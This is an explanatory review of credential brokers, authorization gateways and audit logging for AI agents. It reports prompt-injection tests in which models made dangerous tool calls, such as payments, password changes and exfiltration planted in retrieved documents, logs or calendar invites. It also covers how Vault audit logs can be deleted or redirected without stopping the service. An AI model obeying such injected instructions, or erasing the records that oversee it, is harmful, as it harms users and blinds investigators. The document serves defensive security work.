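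Kodathala first measured how often language models refuse dangerous requests without a gateway. The eight attack scenarios came from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email, chat, file and shell access. Two of the scenarios planted the attack in documents that the agent retrieved. Each of 15 models faced each scenario five times, at different settings for output randomness. A model counted as refusing a scenario only if it did not make the dangerous call in any of the five runs.

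| Share of scenarios refused | Models |
|---|---|
| 100% | Claude Fable 5 |
| 75% | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, MiMo V2.5 Pro, MiniMax M3 |
| 62% | GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| 50% | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 |
| 38% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 25% (of four scenarios only) | Qwen3 Max |

The abstract gives a range of 38 to 100 per cent, excluding Qwen3 Max because its provider's rate limits cut its test short. Price was a poor guide to how many scenarios a model would refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 22 times as much per case as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheapest model, and refused only one more scenario.

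These figures describe the worst of five runs, so they make the models look less reliable than single-run figures would. A model with a 10 per cent chance of making the dangerous call on each run would make it at least once in five runs about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A model that "refused half" may therefore have refused far more than half of the individual requests.

Of the 116 combinations of model and scenario, 44 produced a dangerous call, and the gateway kept all 44 from reaching a tool. Kodathala set the requester's role to non-owner, and every scenario needed a tool that the policy reserved for owners, so the gateway was bound to refuse. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the gateway is valuable because it gives the same result whichever model is in use. That is a fair point, since a company could then change models without changing what its agents may do. The experiment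 doesn't show how often the same policy would block legitimate work.

The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, while the model's own call took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The gateway measurement covers local policy evaluation, so it presumably excludes the network trip to a gateway on another machine.

The second main test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Kodathala paired banking tasks with attacks and ran 20 pairs in each condition, with Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The policy allowed payments only to known payees.

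| Condition | Attacks that succeeded, Fable 5 | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 3 Flash | Ordinary tasks completed, Fable 5 | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| aiAuthZ | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Two attacks succeeded against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. aiAuthZ blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which is why each model completed fewer ordinary tasks. While under attack, Gemini 3 Flash completed 40 per cent of its tasks with the gateway and 60 per cent without it.

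No attack succeeded against either model even without a defence, so aiAuthZ couldn't reduce the number of successful attacks, and it's unclear how much harm the seven blocked calls would have done. Kodathala concludes that the gateway's drawbacks outweighed its benefits for Fable 5 on these tasks. The signed messages didn't help either, because the hidden instruction took effect in the real user's session and so had that user's authority. Only the payee list stopped the calls, and any other gate with the same list would have blocked them.

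Three smaller tests also favoured the gateway:

- Kodathala rebuilt the 11 incidents from *Agents of Chaos* and ran six models through each. Seven were failures of identity or authorisation, and the gateway blocked all six dangerous calls that the models made in those cases.
- Nine of the 11 incidents were of a kind the gateway is meant to stop. The full policy stopped all nine, a version that checked arguments but not identity stopped four, and a version with only delegation tokens stopped none. The two weaker versions imitate other researchers' designs but don't run their code.
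- Five models read a harmful instruction buried in logs of roughly 500 to 48,000 tokens. They acted on it in 12 of 20 cases, and the gateway blocked all 12.

The paper is a preprint by one author, who also built the system. The scenarios and main case studies come from the same collection of incidents as the analysis that shaped the policy, so perfect scores on them are weak evidence about attacks the author hadn't seen. AgentDojo is a better test because other people wrote it, and aiAuthZ did less well there. Kodathala didn't directly compare aiAuthZ with defences that run inside the agent's program, so it is unclear how much security the separate machine adds. The code and transcripts are public, so other researchers can check the results.

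Nearly every experiment sent the model's calls straight to the policy engine, which is the bigger gap for complete mediation. The models had no other route, so the zero in the results is the rate for calls that reach the policy engine. The paper reports no attack trials against the locked-down network or the placeholder system, which are supposed to keep calls on the path through the broker.

### CapSeal's narrow actions

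CapSeal (Jin, Guo and Cheung, April 2026) lends the agent permission for a specific action instead of a key or token. The paper calls this permission a capability, an old term in computer security for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use something. A broker on the agent's machine holds the secrets and carries out the actions.

The agent opens a session and asks for a capability, such as permission to send one kind of request to one web address. If the policy allows it, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session and over that connection, so a thief can't use it elsewhere. To act, the agent submits the handle with the details of the request. The broker checks the expiry time, the number of uses and a set of markers that prevent replay. If these checks pass, the broker adds the real credential and makes the call.

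For web requests, a capability can fix the method, the host, the path and the structure of the message body. For the standup post, a body structure that accepted only #engineering as the channel would keep the agent to that channel even if Slack's own permissions were broader, and limiting the capability to one use would stop the agent from posting repeatedly. But somebody has to write and maintain a precise description of every permitted action.

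SSH is the standard way to run commands on a remote machine. The broker runs each SSH command itself, so the agent never gets a connection it could use for something else. The broker restricts the host, user, form of the command and amount of output, and it checks the remote machine's identity against a stored key.

The paper reports results, although its abstract mentions only an "evaluation plan". Jin and colleagues used scripted prompts and real requests to local test servers to compare CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent its secrets directly.

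| Test | Two baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web key leaked when a prompt asked for it | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key leaked when a prompt asked for it | 0% | 0% |
| Credential used outside its permitted scope | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests completed | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows only that an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have, which was true by design. The test of use outside the permitted scope is more relevant to narrow capabilities, but the baselines also scored zero, so it provides no evidence that CapSeal's restrictions help. The reported confidence intervals imply about 100 trials for each figure. The median delay was negligible, at 0.149 milliseconds for a web request and 0.208 milliseconds for an SSH command. However, these calls went to servers on the same machine, which is the easiest case.

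CapSeal also relies on the operating system to keep the agent away from the broker's memory and files. Jin and colleagues assume that an attacker does not have full administrative control of the machine. An agent running with administrator rights would break that assumption without an attacker first having to take over the machine.

### Permitted calls that combine into harm

Even with complete mediation, where every call is checked, calls that are acceptable individually can do harm in combination. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer records to answer support questions and to post to a channel that outside contractors can see. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent expose the records to the contractors. Kodathala acknowledges that aiAuthZ can't rule this out, although limits on arguments reduce the opportunities.

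The two permissions may also belong to different agents. An attacker who controls several agents can combine their narrow tokens, which Hartman lists as a high-severity threat. His main defense is software that looks for suspicious patterns across agents, but he includes it only at the highest of his three feature levels. The software needs time to learn what normal activity looks like, so a new deployment has less protection at first.

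An older approach tracks the information itself. Saltzer and Schroeder describe ADEPT, an early system that recorded the classification of everything a program had read and gave the program's output the highest of those levels. A broker could similarly stop an agent from posting to outsiders once the agent had read customer records in the same session. This would block many harmless posts, such as a standup summary written after a support question. It would also work only if the agent's reads went through the broker, which they don't when the agent calls services directly with a token.

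### When the broker itself is compromised

Sending every call through one broker makes that broker more valuable to an attacker. The broker is also a mechanism that all its users share and depend on, and Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise such mechanisms because a mistake in one can harm everybody.

An attacker who takes over aiAuthZ's gateway gets the service keys and can also sign messages as any user, because the gateway and the user share the same signing key. Kodathala concedes that a fully compromised gateway defeats the design. If users signed with private keys that the gateway never held, the attacker could not forge their messages, but signing would be slower and there would be more keys to manage.

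CapSeal's broker grants capabilities, enforces them and records their use, so one successful attack could compromise all three functions. Jin and colleagues propose moving the sensitive parts into a protected area of the processor that the operating system can't read, but the current prototype doesn't do this. CB4A limits the damage better by separating the component that makes access decisions from the one that handles keys, though an attacker who takes over the key-handling component can still read the keys it fetches.

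aiAuthZ's size is another weakness. It is a web application that uses a database and several outside libraries, including a large image-processing package for reading the QR codes it issues as receipts. Its 58 automated tests all pass, but passing tests falls far short of Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the whole mechanism. A broker that makes calls itself also grows with each added service. Moving the receipts and other extras into a separate process without access to the keys would leave less code to verify.

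An organisation can also split its keys among several brokers. Suppose it has 40 keys and each broker has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year.

| Arrangement | Expected keys exposed per year | Chance that some keys are exposed | Chance that all 40 are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broker with 40 keys | 0.4 | 1% | 1% |
| Four brokers with ten keys each | 0.4 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

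Splitting the keys among four brokers makes losing all the keys at once very unlikely, but it makes a small breach more likely and doesn't reduce the expected loss. The risk of losing everything is that low only if the brokers fail independently. If all four run the same software, a malicious update like the one to LiteLLM could compromise them together.

A hosted service concentrates the risk further. Hartman suggests that a provider could run CB4A for many customers, each running only the identity software beside its agents. The provider would probably be better at security than a small company, but a breach could expose the keys of every customer whose vault the provider failed to isolate.

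## What an audit record of delegated access must say

A broker that every call passes through is well placed to record what agents do with the access people give them. If an agent posts an embarrassing message in #engineering, investigators will want to know who granted the authority, which agent used it, what it requested, which rule or person allowed the request, and what happened next.

These questions determine which fields the record needs. The twelve fields in Hartman's proposed log format for CB4A cover some of the questions much better than others.

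| Question | What the record needs | What CB4A's format provides |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the authority? | The user and the user's instruction | The user's ID, inside the agent's ID; no instruction |
| Which agent used it? | The agent, its session and any agents that passed the task on | The ID of the agent that made the request |
| What did it request? | The service, action, target, permission and arguments | The service, action and permission |
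| Which rule or person allowed it? | The rule, the policy version and the approver | The decision, approval tier and approver |
| What happened? | Each call and the service's reply | An event type for "usage", with no field for the result |

Surapani and colleagues give a similar list of fields and add links to the earlier messages and documents that influenced a call. Those links could show that an instruction hidden in a web page led to the post. They also take the most resources to store and search of any part of the record.

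### Completing the standup entry

Here is Hartman's format, with the fields in a different order, filled in for the moment when the broker issues the standup token. The user, Maria, and the identifiers are invented:

```
{
  "event_type": "issuance",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
  "correlation_id": "corr-318",
  "agent_spiffe_id": "spiffe://example.com/agent/maria/session-812",
  "target_service": "slack",
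  "target_action": "chat.postMessage",
  "credential_scope": ["channels:write"],
  "credential_ttl_seconds": 60,
  "decision": "approved",
  "decision_tier": "auto",
  "approver_identity": "auto",
  "envelope_hash": "9f2c..."
}
```

The log doesn't record the channel. The envelope that the agent submitted includes it, along with the agent's explanation and a reference to Maria's instruction, but the log holds only a hash of the envelope. Nobody can reverse the hash, and guessing the envelope's contents won't help because each envelope contains its own request ID. Hartman includes the explanation solely so that investigators can reconstruct incidents, yet he never explicitly requires the broker to keep the envelopes. An implementer who followed the log format literally could keep the hash but not the envelope.

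The policy decision point loads its rules from a versioned store and, according to the draft, logs its reasons for each decision, but the format has no field for the version or the reasons. Suppose an administrator bans automated posts to #engineering on Tuesday. An investigator who reads the rules on Friday could wrongly conclude that the broker broke them by allowing such a post on Monday. With the version number and the envelope, the investigator could run the request through Monday's rules and check the decision. If the broker also compares requests with the agent's past behaviour, the investigator also needs that history as it stood on Monday.

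The format has some smaller gaps. It has only one field for permissions, even though the policy decision point can grant a narrower permission than the agent requested. An emergency override takes two people, but the format has only one approver field and no approval tier for overrides.

These extra fields would fill most of the gaps in the issuance entry:

```
"user": "maria",
"task_id": "task-204",
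"delegation_chain": ["maria", "standup-agent"],
"resource": "#engineering",
"requested_scope": ["channels:write"],
"policy_version": "41",
"matched_rule": "standup-posts",
"token_id": "tok-7c1"
```

The post itself needs its own entry, because it happens later and may fail:

```
{
  "event_type": "usage",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:00:04Z",
  "correlation_id": "corr-318",
  "token_id": "tok-7c1",
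  "resource": "#engineering",
  "arguments_ref": "encrypted-store/5520",
  "outcome": "posted",
  "observed_by": "slack-log"
}
```

The last field identifies the system that observed the call, which matters because the broker often can't observe it. The message text is in a separate encrypted store, so most people can read the log without seeing it.

### Traces and the model's own account

Developers usually keep a trace of an agent's run for debugging. It may contain the prompts, the model's intermediate text, tool results and the time each step took. Developers can reasonably keep one run in ten, delete traces after a week, or change the format at any time. An audit record with those gaps would be of little use to someone investigating a particular post. The program that runs the agent usually writes the trace, so an attacker who controls that program may be able to change it.

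HashiCorp's *Audit logging*, part of the documentation for the secrets store Vault, similarly separates server logs from audit logs. Server logs cover information such as process errors and configuration warnings, while audit logs cover requests and responses in detail, except for a short list of exempt addresses.

A trace is still useful in an investigation. The audit record may establish that the standup agent posted the message under Maria's authority, while the trace shows that the agent had just read a web page containing the same words. Including the correlation ID in both lets an investigator match them.

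The model's own explanation for a call is weaker evidence than either. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, so it may not match what led to the call, even without an attacker. CB4A treats the explanation as evidence and never as grounds for approval. A request for administrator access to GitHub with the explanation "Post weekly standup summary" is a good reason to investigate, but an explanation that fits the request proves very little, because an attacker would make sure it fit.

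The reference to Maria's instruction has the same weakness. The agent fills it in, in the same part of the envelope as the explanation, and Hartman describes no check that the instruction exists or that Maria gave it. An agent could attach any task number it had seen, so the `task_id` in the completed entry is only the agent's claim unless another component verifies it.

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, partly solves this problem by requiring each tool call to cite the user's latest signed message, so the record connects every call to a real message from a real person. However, this doesn't establish that the message caused the call. If Maria asks for a summary of a web page and the agent posts something because of an instruction on that page, the record will still connect the post to Maria's request.

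### Delegation and impersonation

The standup example has one user and one agent, but an agent often passes part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. The record must then include the whole delegation chain, from the person who granted the authority through each agent that acted under it.

OAuth, a widely used family of standards for giving programs access to accounts, has a way to express this chain. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a published IETF standard also known as RFC 8693, describe how a program can trade one token for another. They distinguish two kinds of result:

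- In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user. The service that receives it can't distinguish the agent from the user.
- In delegation, the new token identifies both, so the service knows that the agent is acting for the user.

A delegation token identifies the user in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field. Suppose Maria asks a planning agent to handle the standup, and the planning agent asks a posting agent to write to Slack.

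1. Maria logs in and receives a token with herself as the subject.
2. The planning agent sends Maria's token and its own to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The server returns a token with Maria as the subject and the planning agent as the actor.
3. The planning agent passes that token to the posting agent.
4. The posting agent exchanges it in the same way, adding its own token as proof of identity. The server makes the posting agent the current actor and places the planning agent inside it.

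The final token contains:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://chat.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "scope": "channels:write",
  "exp": 1791190860,
  "act": {
    "sub": "posting-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "planning-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the call, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. Without the `act` field, this would be an impersonation token, and a service that logged it would record only that Maria had posted. A program that sends the user's token without its own can only get an impersonation token. Even when it sends both, the authorization server decides whether to include the actor.

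Jones and colleagues forbid services from considering earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a call. A service may consider the posting agent but not the planning agent, whose name is included only for information. That name may be the most useful part of the token for an investigator, because it identifies the agent that passed on the bad instruction.

The chain names each agent but not the permissions each one received, so it can't show that the planning agent passed on less authority than it had. Under the standard, each exchange is also a one-time event that doesn't closely link the old token to the new one. The authorization server therefore needs to log every exchange, with the permissions before and after.

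Many systems don't record the actor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that they often infer it from the application's registration instead. If a company runs ten agents under one registered application, all ten look the same. McGuinness proposes a consistent way to carry the user and the actor across different kinds of token, but the proposal is an individual draft.

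CB4A has no field for a chain of delegation. Its agent ID has room for one user and one session, and the draft doesn't specify what a sub-agent's ID should contain. Hartman also sketches a future token that services could check directly. Its subject is the agent, whereas the subject in the OAuth example is the user. Software written for the OAuth arrangement would record the agent as the person who granted the authority.

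Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Their own review suggests one reason. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, an investigator can trace a call to the role the agent runs under, but that role doesn't identify the person the agent is working for.

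Even a complete, signed chain proves only that certain keys were used to approve certain steps. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proving that a person intended the result, which they consider an open problem. Maria's signature on "handle the standup" doesn't prove that she wanted this message in this channel.

### What agent frameworks provide by default

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined how well existing systems control and record delegated access. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output and set eight requirements:

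- a chain of authority that leads back to a person
- permissions that can only narrow at each step
- credentials that work only for the agent that received them
- short credential lifetimes
- automatic replacement of keys
- prompt revocation
- a complete, tamper-evident audit trail
- access decisions made outside the model.

The paper compared the default settings of three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the MCP authorization specification against the eight requirements. The frameworks met none of them. MCP fully met one, short credential lifetimes, and partly met five. It didn't narrow permissions at each step or provide the audit trail.

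The evidence behind these ratings varies. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but they only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. They also rate MCP inconsistently. In their comparison of frameworks, it gets no credit for auditing and partial credit for replacing keys and for revocation. In a separate comparison of nine standards and token formats, it gets partial credit for auditing and none for the other two. None of the nine fully met the audit requirement.

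They then built a small broker, about 160 lines of Python. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token with narrower permissions, tied to the receiving agent's identity. It checks every tool call and logs the delegation chain. For comparison, they built a default setup in which every agent shares one powerful credential and the model decides what to allow.

| Test | Default setup | Broker |
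|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of attack on delegated access | All succeeded | All blocked |
| 11 attacks on the broker's own design | Not applicable | All blocked |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | Not applicable | None accepted |
| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
| Time per decision | Not reported | 2.6 microseconds |

Most of these results follow from the design. A sub-agent with permission for one or two actions can reach only those actions, and random changes to a properly signed token should never produce a valid one. The tests do suggest that the code has no obvious mistakes. In a further test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity could also use a stolen token, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected. The broker depends on another system to establish which agent is calling.

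The four attacks include the confused deputy, which the broker can block only when the misuse falls outside the agent's permissions. If the posting agent is allowed to post in #engineering and an attacker chooses the words, the broker will allow the post and log a valid chain.

Dantuluri and Sundi report no test of the log, such as whether it captured every call or whether an investigator could reconstruct an attack from it. The checks they list as part of each decision don't include writing the log entry, so a broker that waits until the record is safely stored will probably be slower. They also tested without a live model and haven't released the code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

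### What each kind of broker can observe

A perfect log format doesn't help if the broker never sees the event. What it sees depends on how it lends the credential.

| Event | Broker makes the call | Broker issues a token | Broker hands over the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each call to the service | Yes | No | No |
| Arguments and reply | Yes | No | No |
| End of access | Yes | Yes, from the expiry time | Only if revocation succeeds |

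Under the model Hartman recommends, the broker therefore can't write CB4A's "usage" entries by itself. A standup agent that posted once and one that posted 300 times in the same minute would leave identical records at the broker, so an investigator also needs Slack's log.

Matching the two logs may be difficult. CB4A's format has no field for a token's ID, and the agent has no reason to send the correlation ID to Slack, so an investigator would have to match entries by time, action and account. If two agents use the same Slack account in the same minute, those details may not be enough to tell them apart. Hartman's future token would solve this by carrying its own ID and the envelope's hash, but only for services that support the new format and log both values.

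The service's log may also be poor, because a server that doesn't check who is calling can't reliably record the caller's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a measurement of 7,973 public MCP servers in which more than 40 per cent offered tools without any authentication.

When the broker hands over the real key, several agents may use the same key over time, so the service's log may not show which agent used it either. Hartman wants the broker to flag these cases in the audit log, though his format has no field for that.

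A gateway can also record a request without recording its result. aiAuthZ normally leaves the call to the agent's program, so "allowed" in its log doesn't mean the call happened. Vault logs both the requests it receives and its responses. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, an older page of Vault's documentation, an investigator can match each request to its response through a unique ID. If a request has no logged response, its outcome is unknown, and an investigator shouldn't treat it as a failure. But even a complete Vault log covers only exchanges with Vault. If an agent reads a Slack key from Vault, the log includes that read but not the messages the agent sends with the key.

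### Why refused calls belong in the record

An audit record should include refused calls, even though they have no effect outside the broker, because they are often the clearest sign of an attack. Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a hidden request to email the user's salary details to an outsider. The assistant reads the calendar, then tries to look up the salary and send the email, but the gate refuses both attempts.

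A log of only successful calls would contain just an ordinary read of the calendar. If the log also records refusals, an investigator can see that something in the calendar redirected the agent, and can look for the same invitation in other people's calendars. In Surapani and colleagues' design, the user can also review the refusal and confirm it, approve the action once, or narrow the permission.

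To find faulty rules, people also need a record of refusals. The airline experiment could show that its baggage gate was nearly always wrong only because its records included the blocked calls.

When a broker refuses a request, the audit entry should include the reason. aiAuthZ records short codes such as `role_not_in_allowlist:member` and also logs failed attempts to authenticate. CB4A's format can record that the broker denied a request or that an approval timed out, but has no field for the reason and no value for a refusal caused by a broken component. An administrator who saw 50 denials in an hour couldn't tell from those entries whether an agent was misbehaving or the vault was down.

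### Secrets and personal data in the log

A complete record may contain message texts, customer details and passwords, so it can become as attractive to a thief as the systems it covers. Redaction, which means removing or masking sensitive values before writing the entry, can reduce this risk, but it is hard to get right in advance because the software has to recognise every sensitive value. It can also remove what an investigator later needs, such as the text of an embarrassing message.

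Vault replaces most text values in its audit log with a keyed hash. For a value *v* and a secret key *k*, it writes

*h* = HMAC(*k*, *v*)

where HMAC is a standard way to compute a hash that depends on a key. Someone who reads the log can't recover *v*. An authorised investigator who already has a suspected value can ask Vault to compute its hash and look for a match. If a company finds a leaked token online, for example, it can search the log for that token without the log ever having contained it.

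The key matters because many values are easy to guess. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so a thief with an ordinary hash of one could try them all almost instantly. With a keyed hash, the thief also needs the key or access to the Vault function that computes the hashes. An organisation should therefore restrict that function to a few people.

Vault's protection has some gaps. It doesn't hash numbers or true-or-false values, so a PIN sent as a number is readable in the log unless the sender puts it in quotation marks. By default, it also doesn't hash the request headers it records. If an administrator turns off a log destination, Vault can no longer compute hashes that match its old entries, even if somebody turns it back on. This makes the old log safer but much less useful. An investigator can use keyed hashes to confirm that an agent posted a particular sentence, but not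 to recover an unknown one.

aiAuthZ keeps sensitive contents readable for a limited time. It encrypts messages, arguments and results, and once they pass a set age it deletes the encrypted contents but keeps the row. The remaining row still contains the decision and a hash of the content, and the gateway's check for altered records still works. Kodathala argues that this lets an organisation erase personal data without breaking the audit history.

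This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't erase everything. The remaining hash appears to be unkeyed, like the one in aiAuthZ's signed messages. If so, anyone with the log could still guess a short or predictable message and confirm the guess by hashing it. The reason codes can also contain details, such as the path of a file the agent tried to open. Old backups may still hold the encrypted contents, which anyone with the gateway's master key can read.

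CB4A could do something similar with little change. Its log contains no message text, but an agent's explanation can include personal information, such as "Email Ana about her sick leave". The broker could keep each envelope in a separate encrypted store and delete the envelope on a schedule, leaving only its hash in the permanent log. If each request ID is random and appears nowhere else, nobody could recover Ana's details from the hash by guessing. Investigators would lose the channel and the explanation when the envelope is deleted, so the broker should first copy the channel into the log entry.

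## Making sure the record is written and stays intact

Even a detailed log entry is useless if the broker never saves it or someone later changes it. To prevent missing entries, Hartman requires CB4A to issue no credentials while the audit trail is unavailable. Without that rule, an attacker could fill the log's disk and then use an agent's access without being logged.

### Vault's version of the rule

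HashiCorp's secrets store, Vault, has followed a similar rule since at least 2017. Auditing is off in a new installation until an administrator enables it. HashiCorp says Vault then sends every audit entry to all enabled log destinations and refuses a request unless at least one of them saves the entry. A destination can be a file, the operating system's log service (syslog) or a network connection to another program.

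If an administrator disables Vault's last audit destination, Vault stops logging and no longer refuses requests it can't log, so it keeps supplying secrets. HashiCorp's *Best practices for audit logging* recommends an alert for changes to the audit configuration. The alert should go to someone who can't make those changes.

The rule also complicates repairs. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* describes a Vault server whose log file is on a full disk. The operator can't just add another log destination, because Vault would have to log that request too. Somebody has to free or add space first. A dedicated volume for the log at least stops other programs from using up its space.

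A working log can still reject an entry. If a request lists thousands of certificates, the entry may be too long for syslog, and Vault won't complete the request. Vault has an option to log the number of items in such a list instead of their names. This keeps the entry short, but an investigator can't see which names the caller received.

### When one of two destinations fails

HashiCorp recommends at least two destinations of different types for Vault's audit log, including one that sends entries to a remote system. Whether this keeps Vault running depends on how a destination fails. An older page of its documentation distinguishes between a destination that returns an error and one that never finishes the write.

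| Log file | Network destination | What Vault does |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the entry | Saves the entry | Completes the request, with two copies of the entry |
| Saves the entry | Returns an error | Completes the request, with one copy |
| Saves the entry | Hangs | Waits until the network destination recovers |
| Returns an error | Returns an error | Refuses the request |

If Vault sends audit entries to both a file and a network destination, and the network destination hangs, Vault waits even though it can still write the entry to the file. Adding a network destination to make Vault more reliable therefore also adds a failure that can stop it.

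HashiCorp's current overview of audit logging says only that Vault saves each entry to at least one destination, without making this distinction. But the recovery tutorial still warns that a blocked destination can stop Vault, and the documentation for OpenBao, an open-source fork of Vault, keeps the distinction. It seems safest to assume that one hung destination can stop the whole system until a test shows otherwise.

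Vault releases no secrets during a hang, so the rule holds. A time limit on each write would turn the hang into an error and let the request continue with one copy of the log entry. This can make the logs confusing, because a slow destination may save an entry after the time limit has passed.

Since each entry has to be saved in only one log, any single log may be incomplete. For example, if the network destination returns errors from 10:00 to 10:10 and the file's disk is full from 14:00 to 14:20, only the file has the entries from the first period and only the network log has those from the second. The full history consists of every entry that appears in at least one of the logs.

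HashiCorp suggests using the request's ID to remove duplicates. Because a request and its response share an ID, matching on the ID alone would discard half the history, so an investigator should also match on the type of entry.

The copies can also reveal tampering if an entry appears in one log but not the other. But an outage produces the same difference, so the investigator needs to know when each destination was down. Vault's counts of failed log writes can help with that.

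### Accepting an entry and keeping it

In *Vault file audit log availability behaviour*, a user on HashiCorp's forum describes trying to make Vault stop by tampering with its audit log file. The user changed the file's owner, removed all its permissions and then deleted it. Vault continued to read and write secrets in all three versions tested, the newest being 1.21.2. After a restart, Vault created a new, empty file.

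A HashiCorp support article confirms that removing the file doesn't stop Vault, which holds the file open and never checks whether it still exists. According to HashiCorp's *Vault SIGHUP Behavior*, Vault also keeps writing to a moved or renamed file until it receives a signal to reopen its logs. On Linux, deleting an open file removes its name, but programs that have it open can keep using it. The system discards the contents when the last of them closes the file. Every write in the user's test therefore succeeded, and the entries presumably disappeared at the restart.

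Administrators regularly use this behaviour to rename a full log file and signal Vault to start another without losing any entries. But it also lets anyone with full control of the server erase the local log without interrupting the service.

HashiCorp has an emergency procedure for when the network destination for Vault's audit log is down. The administrator edits the Vault server's hosts file so that the destination's name points to the server itself, then starts netcat, a small program that accepts a connection and prints whatever it receives. Vault then connects and resumes work, even though its audit log may be going to a terminal window.

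How much protection an accepted entry gives depends on where it is when the broker goes ahead.

| Where the entry is | What can destroy it |
|---|---|
| A queue in the broker's memory | A crash of the broker |
| The operating system's memory | A power cut |
| A disk on the same machine | A disk failure or an administrator of that machine |
| Write-once storage that somebody else controls | A failure of that storage, or misconduct by whoever runs it |

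Hartman recommends write-once storage but doesn't specify how the broker should check that the audit log is available. A periodic health check would leave a gap, because the log could fail just after passing it. It is safer for the broker to wait until the storage confirms that it has saved the entry for the current request, although waiting for safer storage makes each request slower.

### What a crash leaves behind

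A broker that acts first and logs afterwards may crash in between, leaving an action with no record. If it logs "posted" before it posts, the same crash leaves a record of something that never happened. The usual solution is to write two entries, one for the intent and one for the outcome:

```
id = new_id()
if not save_entry("intent", id, call):
    refuse(call)
else:
    result = run(call)
    if not save_entry("outcome", id, result):
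        raise_alarm(id)
```

Suppose the broker makes the standup agent's call to Slack itself, and crashes.

| When the broker crashes | What the log contains | Whether the message is in Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Before it saves the intent | Nothing | No |
| After the intent, before the call | Intent | No |
| During the call | Intent | Perhaps |
| After the call, before it saves the outcome | Intent | Yes, if Slack accepted it |
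| After it saves the outcome | Intent and outcome | The outcome entry gives the answer |

If an intent has no outcome, the record doesn't show whether the message was posted, so somebody has to check the Slack channel. The broker could do some of this checking itself when it restarts, by listing the unfinished intents, querying each service and adding a late outcome that names the service's log as its source. It shouldn't repeat a call unless the service recognises the call's ID and ignores duplicates, because otherwise the message might appear twice.

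The broker can reach the same state without crashing if the log fails while a call is running. HashiCorp's support article includes a 2017 demonstration in which Vault sent its only audit log to a netcat window. After stopping netcat, the demonstrator asked Vault for a new token and got an internal error. Vault's server log contained an error about failing to record the response, so Vault had probably created the token by then. It contained no such error for the request, although netcat had already stopped. The operating system may have accepted the request entry into a buffer before detecting the closed connection.

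Withholding the response works well for a secrets store, because a token that nobody receives can do little harm. It works badly for a Slack message, which stays in the channel whatever the broker returns. The agent may also take the error to mean that the message wasn't posted, and post it again.

In CB4A, the log's "approval" entry could serve as the intent and "issuance" as the outcome. Hartman's nine-step summary of a request puts logging last, after the token has expired, but he presumably didn't mean that as the actual order, since a broker that logged so late couldn't follow his own rule. An implementer should save the approval before the credential delivery point fetches the long-lived key, and save the issuance before the agent receives the token. A crash could then leave a token that nobody received, but any token an agent is using would have a record.

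Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, saves each decision before returning it to the agent's program, so by default its log records an intent for every call it allows but not the outcome.

### Stopping everything or only the risky calls

Official US guidance is looser than Hartman's rule or Vault's. CSF Tools' *AU-5*, a copy of the relevant control in NIST's catalogue, requires an organisation to alert chosen people within a set time when logging fails, and to take any further action it has decided on. Suggested actions include shutting the system down and overwriting the oldest records, but the organisation may also decide to only send the alert.

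Overwriting old records is a poor choice for a credential broker, because an attacker who controlled an agent could make harmless requests until their records overwrote the record of a harmful one.

An optional extension, AU-5(4), comes closer to CB4A. It requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or reduced service when logging fails, unless the organisation has another way to log. NIST doesn't include it in any baseline. The High baseline adds a warning when log storage is filling up and real-time alerts for chosen failures, both of which would help a broker's operator. But a company could meet even that baseline with a broker that keeps issuing tokens when its log is down.

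AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* describes a gateway for agents' tool calls that keeps a queue of security events in memory. When the queue is full, the gateway denies calls that change something or carry a high risk but still allows low-risk reads.

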